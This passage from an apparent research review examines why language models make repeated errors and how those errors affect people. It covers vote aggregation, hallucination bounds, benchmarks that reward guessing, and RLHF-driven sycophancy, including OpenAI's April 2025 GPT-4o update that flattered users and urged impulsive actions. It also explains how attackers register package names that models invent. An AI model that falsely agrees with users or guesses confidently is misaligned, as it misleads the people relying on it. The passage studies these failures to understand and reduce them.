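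A vote among different models can still work well if their wrong answers are spread across different options. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) models a panel's accuracy using the average accuracy of its members, the correlation between their errors, and the chance that a model that errs will give the same wrong answer that other models tend to give. Suppose each model has a 40% chance of answering a difficult four-option question correctly. If the wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three options, each gets about 20% of the votes and the right answer wins. If 80% of the wrong answers go to one option, that option gets 48% of the votes and wins, even though the models are just as accurate as before.

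*LLMs as a Jury* also compares panels of different models with repeated samples from one model. Agreement among repeated samples can be a better guide than agreement within a panel to whether the chosen answer is right, even though the repeated samples give less accurate answers overall. A panel can correct some errors that one model would repeat, but not those that most of its members share.

The best way to combine judges' verdicts depends on which judges share errors. Hossain and colleagues find that different voting methods suit errors that most judges make and errors concentrated in a smaller group. If three of ten judges come from the same model family and make the same mistakes, giving each of them less weight could help, but reweighting won't correct a mistake that nine of the ten share. Since it isn't possible to tell from the verdicts alone which pattern is present, Hossain and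 colleagues advise using examples with trusted answers to choose the voting method before applying it to new ones.

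## What error patterns show about training

When a dozen models give the same wrong answer, or one model keeps siding with its users, the pattern is evidence about how developers trained them, but several causes can produce the same pattern. For example, a model that always gives a poet's birthday as 15 June may have learned the date from a faulty web page. Or its training text may have contained no date, and 15 June may be the guess the model is most likely to produce.

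How much an error pattern reveals about training also depends on how common each cause of error is. Suppose that 20 of a model's 100 errors come from misconceptions in its training text and 80 come from facts that the text hardly covers. If the model repeats 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, it repeats 48 errors, 16 from misconceptions and 32 from poorly covered facts. Two thirds of the repeated errors then come from poorly covered facts, even though an error from a misconception is twice as likely to be repeated.

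| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | What else could leave the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of human text | Popular misconceptions that many models share | Faulty answer keys, or a weakness common to many models |
| Facts that rarely appear in the training text | Wrong answers that vary between samples and models | Conflicting sources, or sampling at a high temperature |
| Grading that rewards guessing | Confident answers where the model should admit ignorance | Preference tuning that penalises hedging |
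| Preference tuning | Errors that follow the user's opinion | Information about the user in the prompt |
| A developer's instruction | A lean that disappears without the instruction | A lean from training that the instruction merely strengthens |

### Imitation of human text

A base model learns to predict what people write, including what they get wrong. If 70% of the web pages that discuss some question repeat a myth about it, a perfect predictor of those pages will repeat the myth 70% of the time. A weaker predictor might not have learned the myth. This imitation should therefore produce an unusual pattern, in which larger models give more false answers on topics that people commonly get wrong.

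*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested GPT-3 and several other models of the time on 817 questions about common misconceptions in 38 categories, including health, law, finance and politics. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. Larger models did better on most other language tasks, so a general lack of ability would not explain this result.

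The test can't show how many of a model's ordinary errors come from imitation, because the researchers chose questions on which imitation was likely to produce false answers. They also didn't check whether changing the training text changed the answers. Slocum and colleagues later did check this, by adding false facts to the training text.

Most models in use today have also had further training. Lin and colleagues expected that training with objectives other than imitating web text would improve truthfulness more than increasing model size alone. Kalai and colleagues note that preference tuning has since reduced common misconceptions. If an assistant still repeats a popular myth, imitation may explain where the myth came from, but not why later training failed to remove it. Small models still do badly on these questions. Qwen3 1.7B scored 16.9%, far below the 58% from 2021, although the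 two figures are hard to compare because the grading methods differed.

Models can also share a systematic error that they didn't learn from human text. For example, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and Meta AI and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made similar mistakes, with some answers as high as 6 and 7. A popular misconception about this count is unlikely. Kalai and colleagues instead point to the way language models receive text, in fragments such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than single letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled the word out and counted correctly. If the two DeepSeek models had similar training data, as Kalai and colleagues assume, bad data can't explain the miscount.

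### Facts that appear only once

Even flawless training text would leave a base model making errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, an article in *Nature* that develops their 2025 paper, prove this by comparing two tasks. One is to generate a statement, and the other is to classify a given statement as valid or invalid. Half the statements in the classification test come from the error-free training distribution, and the other half are errors chosen at random. A language model can act as the classifier by accepting any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. Leaving out some small correction terms, Kalai and colleagues show that

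$$\text{rate of generated errors} \geq 2 \times \text{rate of misclassification}$$

The training text contains clear spelling patterns, so a good model misclassifies few statements about spelling, and the bound on generated errors is close to zero. The text has no pattern that would help a model learn the birthday of someone it never mentions, so the model misclassifies nearly half the statements about that birthday, and the bound is close to 100%.

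The researchers also estimate how many such gaps a model has. They use Alan Turing's idea that the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the probability that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, about 20% of the birthdays people might ask about don't appear at all, so a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about national capitals, which appear many times.

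This bound is close to 20% only for very large collections of facts. The 2025 paper subtracts several terms from the 20%, including $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The guaranteed minimum error rate is only about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with a hundred million. The bound also assumes that the model is calibrated. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it would predict text poorly, so training for prediction alone pushes a model away from this behaviour. Later training could restore some of it.

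The theorem concerns how often a model errs, not whether it repeats the same error. Errors scatter if a model with no information about a birthday spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates, because two samples would then match only once in 365 attempts. But later training can concentrate the probability on fewer answers. The 2025 paper reproduces OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. If tuning moves most of the probability to 15 June, the model will keep giving that date, even though the error began with a missing fact.

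According to the 2025 paper, three models each gave a different wrong title for Kalai's doctoral dissertation, an obscure fact. GPT-4o dated the dissertation to 2002, DeepSeek-R1 to 2005 and Llama 4 Scout to 2007, but Kalai completed it in 2001. In a summary on OpenAI's website, Kalai and colleagues instead attribute three wrong titles to a single chatbot. The discrepancy matters for inferring a cause, because only repeated answers from one model can show that its answer varies. If the titles came from three models, the models don't share one false source, but each might still repeat its own title every time. The three wrong birthdays did come from one model, so they are better evidence of scatter.

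### Grading that rewards guessing

Missing facts explain why a model can't answer correctly, but not why it answers anyway. One reason is that tests encourage guessing when they give no credit for "I don't know". In the *Nature* article, Kalai and colleagues report that the great majority of popular benchmarks grade answers this way. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, so they may select for guessing without intending to.

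Results on SimpleQA, the set of obscure factual questions, show how accuracy can hide the difference. The percentages come from Kalai and colleagues' summary, and the last column is right answers minus wrong answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

Ranked by accuracy, o4-mini comes out slightly ahead, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

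Kalai and colleagues then tested whether grading affects the case for adopting a method that reduces errors. They had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. If a model judged its own two answers consistent, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. This reduced errors in every model but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. For example, a model that guesses right 30% of the time and otherwise gives scattered wrong answers would be right on both guesses only 9% of the time, so the method would remove nearly all its errors but also 21 of every 30 correct answers.

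When the researchers included the penalty for a wrong answer in the question and applied it in scoring, the same method improved all four models' results. With a penalty of 3 or 9 points, the models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by never answering. The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage developers from reducing errors. But the researchers did not retrain the models, so it does not show how much of the guessing in current models comes from such scores.

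This check, like a filter based on semantic entropy, would leave mainly repeated errors in the finished product, and an evaluator might wrongly attribute that pattern to training.

Preference tuning can reward confident guessing too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five publicly available reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. All five scored wrong answers higher when they were stated directly than when they were introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Adding this phrase to the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Evaluators therefore can't tell from a confident guess whether an assistant learned to guess from accuracy tests, from raters who dislike hedging, or from both.

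### How preference tuning can increase agreement

Tests with paired prompts show that assistants often move towards the user's opinion. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when preference tuning should make this more common. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the best-known form of preference tuning.) Training pursues high reward while limiting how far the model moves from its starting point. In the ideal case, the tuned model gives response $y$ with probability

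$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}(y)$ is its probability before tuning, $r(y)$ is its reward, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training pursues reward.

Suppose a user states a falsehood. Before tuning, the model agrees with probability 0.30 and corrects the user with probability 0.70. The reward model scores agreement at 1 and correction at 0.5. With $\beta = 4$, agreement has a weight of $0.30\times e^4 \approx 16.4$ and correction a weight of $0.70\times e^2 \approx 5.2$. After tuning, the probability of false agreement is $16.4/(16.4+5.2)$, or about 0.76. If the scores were swapped, it would be about 0.05. The same procedure can therefore make a model more or less sycophantic, depending on which responses the reward model scores higher.

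The size of the change also depends on the starting model. If $p$ is the initial probability of agreement, and $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the average values of $e^{\beta r}$ for agreeing and correcting responses, the change is

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}$$

In the example, the model's rate of agreement rises by 46 percentage points, from 30% to 76%. With the same rewards, a model that initially agreed 1% of the time would rise to about 7%. An evaluator who compared two assistants after training could easily blame the reward model for a difference that comes from the starting models.

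Average rewards can also mislead, because strong optimisation gives great weight to a few very high scores. Suppose that correcting the user always gets a reward of 0.5, while agreeing gets 0 in 95% of cases and 2 in the other 5%, perhaps because a few agreeing replies are unusually charming. The average reward for agreeing is then only 0.1. With weak optimisation ($\beta = 0.5$), false agreement falls from 30% to about 27%, but with $\beta = 4$ it rises to about 90%. A developer who checked only the average reward would expect tuning to reduce false agreement, but it would do so only if optimisation stayed weak.

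Shapira and colleagues trace the rewards back to the people who compare responses. In their idealised model, whether the reward model is sycophantic depends on the average log-odds that raters prefer an agreeing response to a correcting one. Raters could therefore prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing a sycophantic reward model. For example, if they prefer agreement with a probability of 55% in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 1% in the tenth, the average is about −0.28, which favours correction.

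This preference has no fixed political direction. A rater might reward agreement with people on both sides of the same dispute, so balancing the number of left-wing and right-wing prompts would not remove it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the effect is strongest when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the replies, because that person may hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. They suggest using independent raters but have not tested the conjecture.

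### What reward models prefer

Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour false agreement. They used prompts in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 128 responses, instructing a model to agree with the user in half and to be factual in the other half. The reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The share was slightly larger when the user asked "Are you sure?"

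The researchers then tested whether these scores predict behaviour. One simple way to use a reward model is to sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score. In the earlier example, choosing the best of four answers would produce false agreement unless all four corrected the user, so the probability of false agreement would be $1-0.7^4$, or about 0.76. In the actual test, choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward model scored agreement higher and reduced it where the reward model scored correction higher. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across finished assistants, because the researchers varied how strongly they optimised for reward while keeping the underlying model fixed. A model that had gone through full reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version it started from.

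Fein and colleagues selected questions more strictly, keeping only those on which a reward model scored the correct answer highest when no user offered an opinion. They then added a user's suggestion and recorded how often the reward model favoured the suggested answer.

| Reward model | User suggests a wrong answer | User suggests the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
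| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |

Ideally, the middle column would contain only zeros. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, agreed about equally often with right and wrong suggestions. The newer models distinguished between them but still often abandoned answers they had ranked correctly.

Both the training and the starting model seem to affect how often the models in the table side with mistaken users, although five models are too few to separate the two effects precisely. The AllenAI and Skywork models based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama have similar starting points but different training, and the AllenAI model sided with mistaken users nearly twice as often. The three Skywork models went through the same training procedure from different starting points, and their rates ranged from 24% to 43%.

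Fein and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward sycophancy from reward models by finding a direction in each model's internal activity that represented agreement and subtracting it. A similar method had reduced biases about length and hedging, but this one could not reduce agreement with mistaken users without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. They did not test whether assistants trained with these reward models learned the same biases.

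### What people's choices contain

Evidence from the human preferences used to train reward models is more mixed. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out that agreement is often appropriate. They therefore built an AI grader that takes into account whether the user's claim deserves agreement, and it matched expert judgements on about 92% to 93% of test cases. They applied it to three sets of people's choices between AI responses and calculated, for each set, how often the preferred response was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

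| Dataset | All comparisons | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | +10.6 points | +14.5 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 points | +14.2 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 points | +4.1 points | −2.3 points |

In all three datasets, the two responses were most often equally agreeable. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreeing is correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that raters teach models to flatter users because people generally like agreement.

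These results are compatible with the audits of reward models, because a reward model that learns to favor agreement from training on many valid claims may also favor agreement with false ones. The datasets also came from different people doing different tasks. Chatbot Arena collects votes from members of the public on answers to their own questions, and its data showed the strongest preference for agreement with invalid moral claims. This fits the conjecture about people who rate replies to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also didn't train a model on the human choices, so their results don't show how much sycophancy each dataset would produce.

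The researchers trained models with AI judges, which let them vary the standard of judgement directly. They selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one grading guide that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. Some guides rewarded sycophancy, although nobody had asked for it. One that emphasised social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, for 1,000 steps with each guide.

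Copies trained with guides that emphasised the chosen value agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for copies trained with the opposite guides. A copy trained with a neutral guide scored 37.89%, so emphasising the values added about 2 points. The gap between the opposing guides grew from 0.34 points after 10 training steps to 1.07 after 250 and 2.95 after 1,000, as one would expect if training caused it. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

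In this documented case, harmless-sounding written instructions produced a directional error through training. But the effect was modest, and the researchers had searched for values that would produce it. When they chose 20 values at random, the effects went in both directions. The result therefore doesn't show how often developers introduce sycophancy by accident.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

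One such accident reached ChatGPT's users through an update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. As a hypothetical example, the main signal might score correcting a user at 1 and falsely agreeing at 0.4, while users' ratings score them at 0.3 and 1. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, correction scores 0.86 in total and false agreement 0.52. If the weights are equal, correction scores 0.65 and false agreement 0.70, so training now favours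 false agreement even though neither signal has changed. In the terms used by Hägele and colleagues, this would be a bias in the training objective itself, so a model that met the objective more fully would be more sycophantic.

OpenAI did not catch the problem in its tests before the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update rewarded, so a good result was weak evidence against sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the update.

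The case is good evidence that a change in training can make a deployed assistant more sycophantic, because the behaviour changed after a known update and OpenAI reversed it by restoring the previous version. It is weaker evidence about which change was responsible, because the update also involved memory and fresher data, and OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's account describes an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. Outside researchers must also rely on the company's description of what the update contained.

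### A political lean from training on facts

Preference tuning may also make assistants lean to one political side whatever the user believes. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements that GPT-3.5 Turbo had written on the same topics. Three reward models trained on ordinary human preferences all gave higher average scores to the left-leaning statements.

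The researchers then asked whether training for truthfulness would remove the lean. They turned base models of three sizes into reward models using four sets of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, science questions, the TruthfulQA questions and simple facts that other AI models had written. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still favoured left-leaning statements on average, and the lean usually grew with model size.

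One possible explanation is political content in the training statements. Fulay and colleagues found such content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sets, and they removed it before training the models. Another possibility is that the false statements shared a stylistic feature with the right-leaning ones, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, the researchers trained a very simple model that uses only three-word sequences. It showed a similar lean when trained on the AI-written facts, so style may explain the result there, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three sets.

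The truthfulness-trained reward models strongly favoured left-leaning statements on labour unions, but they favoured right-leaning statements on the death penalty and, slightly, on taxes. Many of these questions depend on values, so higher rewards for left-leaning statements don't show that those statements are truer. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned associations between topics and political positions from their original training text. GPT-3.5 may also have written the left-leaning statements in a more factual style, which the test of three-word sequences might not detect.

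Fulay and colleagues also did not compare training for truth with training for other objectives, so they could not isolate the effect of truth. They could have trained the same base models to make a distinction unrelated to truth, such as between formal and informal writing. If those models leaned left too, training for truthfulness would not be the cause. The researchers tested only reward models, so their results don't show whether an assistant trained with those models would express the same lean.

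### Errors that come from the prompt

Some errors that seem to come from training depend on text that the user never sees. A developer's system prompt could tell an assistant to recommend the developer's products, and the resulting errors would favor those products in every conversation. An evaluator who didn't know about the instruction might blame biased training data.

During the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy quickly, and began restoring the old model the next day. Between these steps, the model had the same training but behaved differently. Someone who first tested it on Monday would have underestimated how sycophantic its training had made it.

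Information in the prompt can have the opposite effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with SycoDrift, their set of 3,298 messages from invented users, each written to invite undeserved agreement. Adding a one-paragraph user profile to the system prompt raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 6.97 points. The rate rose for all 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

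The profile contained no instruction to agree. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the extra text alone was not responsible. The effect shrank when a long conversation about science and mathematics came between the profile and the user's message, but agreement was still 2.42 points higher than with no added context. Real profiles may have smaller effects than these invented ones. Still, a developer who adds a memory feature could make an assistant's errors more systematic without any further training.

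Training and the prompt can also jointly cause an error. A tuned model may follow an instruction that a base model would ignore, and may react to a profile because people preferred personalized answers during training. Removing the instruction or profile from the prompt would then remove the error, even though training had made the model sensitive to that text.

### Comparisons that separate the causes

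Comparing a base model with its tuned version shows whether an error, such as repeating a myth, existed before tuning. Fulay and colleagues cite earlier work by Santurkar and colleagues in which models moved politically left after tuning, which suggests that the later stages of training caused the shift. But tuning usually involves several stages. At OpenAI, for example, a model first learns from examples of ideal responses and then goes through reinforcement learning with several rewards. To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, researchers need to compare the final model with the version from just before that stage, as Shapira and colleagues did. Base models can also be hard to question, because they may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it.

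An evaluator can check whether training encouraged an error by comparing the scores the reward model gives to several of the assistant's possible answers. If corrections score higher but the assistant still agrees with mistaken users, something other than the reward model is probably the cause. If agreement scores higher but the assistant rarely agrees, the starting model may seldom have produced such answers, as in the example where agreement rose only from 1% to 7%. The evaluator needs the reward model that the developer used, since the five audited by Fein and colleagues differed greatly.

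The most direct test of preference tuning is to train two copies of one model on the same prompts, using one set of preferences that rewards false agreement and another that doesn't. Researchers would have to repeat the training several times, because chance differences between runs could look like an effect of the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came close to this by changing the instructions for AI judges while keeping the starting model and training method fixed. The same experiment with human choices would show whether the weak preference for agreement in datasets of those choices is enough to make an assistant sycophantic.

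Removing the system prompt is much easier, but only the developer can be sure that no hidden instructions remain. Public APIs often omit the consumer product's system prompt, so comparing the two can help. But they may also differ in memory, search tools or model version, any of which could explain a difference in their answers.

An evaluator may not be able to attribute an error to a single cause even with a complete set of comparisons, such as measurements of false agreement in a base model and its tuned version, each with and without a system prompt.

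| Model | Without the system prompt | With the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 12% |
| Tuned | 20% | 40% |

Tuning alone adds 10 points and the prompt alone adds 2, but together they add 30. The remaining 18 points appear only when the tuned model receives the prompt. The developer could remove them by changing either the training or the prompt, so a successful change to one does not show that the other played no part in the error.

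## What consistent errors do to the people who rely on them

The harm an error does depends on how people use the answer. To test whether directional errors do more harm than random ones, researchers would have to give people assistants that are wrong by the same amount, one always in the same direction and another at random. Otherwise, any difference in harm might come from the amount of error. Such comparisons seem to be uncommon. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a paper on teams of people and AI systems, notes that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error.

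### Equal error, with and without a direction

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) compared the effects of systematic and random errors on people, using a simple visual task instead of written statements. The 120 participants watched 100 dots move for one second and estimated what percentage went from left to right. They did this 30 times alone and then 30 times with each of three algorithms. One algorithm was always correct. Another overestimated the percentage by up to 49 points, and by 25 on average. The third added random noise to the correct answer and was also wrong by about 25 points on average. If the overestimates were spread evenly over their range, the biased and noisy algorithms also had nearly the same mean squared error (about 820 and 810).

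Participants gave their own estimate before they saw the algorithm's, so they couldn't copy it. Any change in their estimates had to come from what they had learned on earlier trials.

| Condition | Average bias in participants' own estimates | Average size of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.62 points | 15.03 points |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the biased algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
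| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

The biased algorithm made people overestimate, while the noisy one had no significant effect on the direction of their errors. The difference between the two was small, at 1.5 points (95% interval 0.44 to 2.56), or about a quarter of a standard deviation. Participants' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two algorithms, so an individual was no worse off, on average, with the biased one. But a group might be worse off, because averaging many people's estimates would remove most of their scatter but not the bias of 2.66 points.

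Longer exposure strengthened the effect. Another 50 people worked only with the biased algorithm for five blocks of trials, and their bias averaged 5.03 points and grew by about a point per block. Glickman and Sharot did not run the noisy algorithm for as long or test whether the bias lasted after the experiment. Participants also underestimated the biased algorithm's influence, reporting that the accurate one had influenced them more, although the two had equal influence by the researchers' measures.

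People may learn a bias more readily if they think it comes from a machine. In another of the experiments, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy, and then saw the answers of an AI that leaned towards "sad". Half the groups were actually more sad. By the last block, participants called 61.4% of the groups sad, compared with 55.3% among those who saw the same AI's answers but believed a person had given them.

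Real systems usually have both bias and noise, and noise can weaken the effect of a bias. Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025), in *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, simulated officers who decide whether to detain people. An officer starts with a suspicion $z$ between 0 and 1, which advice changes to

$$z^* = z^{\beta} + \varepsilon$$

and detains the person if $z^*$ is at least 0.5. A $\beta$ below 1 biases the advice towards detention, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. If suspicions are evenly distributed, officers detain 50% of people after neutral advice and 75% after noiseless advice with $\beta = 0.5$. Adding noise that ranges evenly from −0.5 to 0.5 brings this down to 67%. However, the simulation can't show that noise improves decisions. Changing the share of guilty people did not change how many people the officers detained in total, so their decisions had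 no connection to guilt. It also added noise to a biased adviser, which is a different test from comparing biased and noisy advisers with the same total error.

### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In one, 804 people each read an online forum post about a dispute in which the forum's members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They imagined being the writer and read an AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds.

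All the differences below are between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received non-sycophantic ones. "Repair" means apologising, making amends or changing one's own behaviour.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right (scale of 1 to 7) | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship (1 to 7) | −1.45 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
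| Trust in the model's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

These effects are fairly large for such brief exposure, especially the effect on people's belief that they were right. Cheng and colleagues measured what people said immediately afterwards and did not check whether anyone later apologised.

The experiment with real conflicts had no neutral comparison. The researchers told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. The difference of 1.04 therefore combines the effects of approval and criticism. If a neutral assistant would have left people halfway between the two groups, the approving assistant would account for only 0.52 of the difference. No one established who was right in these conflicts either, so people who felt more in the right were not necessarily mistaken.

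The imagined disputes provide a better comparison because the other reply agreed with the forum's verdict and was written in the same style as the sycophantic one. If that verdict was correct, the result shows that false reassurance is worse than good advice, but it doesn't show that an assistant that always reassures people does more harm than one that misjudges just as many disputes at random. Each participant read only one reply, and a wrong reply misleads its reader in the same way whether or not it is part of a pattern.

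Random misjudgements would also do harm, since an assistant that sometimes blamed innocent users would lead some of them to apologise needlessly. But users' reactions may make the two kinds of error unequally harmful in the long run. Participants trusted the approving assistant more and were more willing to return to it, so unwarranted approval may keep users whom unwarranted blame would drive away. The same preference can also influence training, as it may have done before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

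### Slanted models and writing assistants

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) describes an experiment in which each participant talked to a randomly assigned version of GPT-3.5, instructed to be liberal, conservative or, for comparison, neutral. Participants gave their opinions on political topics, such as covenant marriage, before and after talking to the model. They also divided a budget among four areas of government, received the model's feedback, asked it questions and submitted a final version. The researchers conclude that a biased model can influence such decisions. Controlling for participants' demographics did not significantly change the results.

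With a neutral group, researchers can measure how far each slant moves people compared with an even-handed model. But each participant had the same version of the model for every task. A test of directional error would also need a group whose model was liberal on some topics and conservative on others, with equally strong arguments. That model might change as many individual opinions, but it would not move a person's views consistently to one side. The tasks also had no correct answers, so a changed opinion or budget shows influence but not necessarily error.

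An AI's slant can influence people who never ask for its opinion. In experiments from 2023, people wrote about social media with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one view, and their answers to a later survey moved towards that view. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the researchers found a similar effect with another topic, and most participants did not notice the assistant's bias. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said that "the process of co-writing doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded."

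Naaman, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, in which a total of 2,582 people wrote about social issues. The abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, reports that the attitudes of people who used a biased autocomplete assistant moved towards the assistant's position. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* adds that the suggestions shifted opinions more than ready-made arguments did, and that this happened among people of all political leanings. The researchers think attitudes shift because users write the biased views themselves, which psychologists know can change what a person believes.

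Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift. This weakens the argument that a consistent bias is less harmful because people can correct for it. Writers who are warned that an assistant is biased still can't tell from the warning which sentences they would have written differently without the assistant.

Comparing autocomplete with ready-made arguments helps test whether autocomplete is especially persuasive, but it can't show whether it matters that the suggestions consistently favour one side. Testing that would require giving some participants an assistant that favoured one side in one sentence and the other side in the next. The experiments on sycophantic advice and slanted chatbots also lack such a group. They give good evidence that directional errors influence people, but not that these errors do more harm than the same amount of random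 error.

### When an invented name keeps coming back

A repeated error can also be dangerous because other people can predict it. Programmers often build software from packages, ready-made pieces of code downloaded from public registries. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) credits Spracklen and colleagues, among others, with showing that this is common and that its frequency depends on the model, its size and the programming language.

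If someone registers a package name that a model invented and puts malicious code under it, a programmer who follows the model's advice will install that code. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that attackers don't have to guess which names to use, because they can see which ones popular models often invent. A name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker, since probably nobody else will receive it.

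The difference can be large even if the error rate is the same. Suppose that 1,000 programmers ask a model the same question, and it invents a package 20% of the time. An attacker asks once too and registers any invented name in the answer. If $q_i$ is the probability that the model gives invented name $i$, the expected number of programmers who receive the attacker's package is

$$1000\sum_i q_i^2$$

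Suppose a coding model invents a package name in 20% of its answers to a question. An attacker asks the question once and registers any package name the model invents, and then 1000 programmers ask the same question. If the model always invents the same name, the expected number of programmers who are given the attacker's package is $1000\times0.2^2 = 40$. If it spreads its inventions evenly over 200 names, each name has a probability of 0.001, and the expected number is only 0.2. The model is wrong equally often in both cases, but the repeated name exposes 200 times as many people on average. Fewer would install the package, since some programmers would check it first.

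Models invent many package names even without random sampling. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models and found that 24.7% of the Python packages they recommended under ordinary sampling did not exist. When the models always chose the most likely next word fragment, the rate was still 19.3%. With that setting, everyone who sends a model the same prompt should get the same invented name. The two rates don't show how often a particular name recurs under ordinary sampling, because the names could differ between the two settings.

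Software can catch an invented package by looking for its name in the registry. This works equally well for repeated and one-off inventions until an attacker registers the name. The lookup then finds a package, and the repeated error passes the check. Repetition gives an attacker an opportunity to profit from the error, even though the error favours nobody when the model makes it and so isn't directional or a lie.

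### Errors that people learn to avoid

Predictability can also help users. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), online workers played a game with an imaginary AI called Marvin, which judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong. Overriding Marvin earned nothing but avoided the risk. Workers couldn't judge the objects themselves but saw the result after every round, so they could do well only by learning when Marvin made mistakes.

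For one worker, Marvin was wrong whenever the object was a small circle. The worker first learned to distrust it on small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and eventually realised that colour didn't matter. Most of this worker's bad decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

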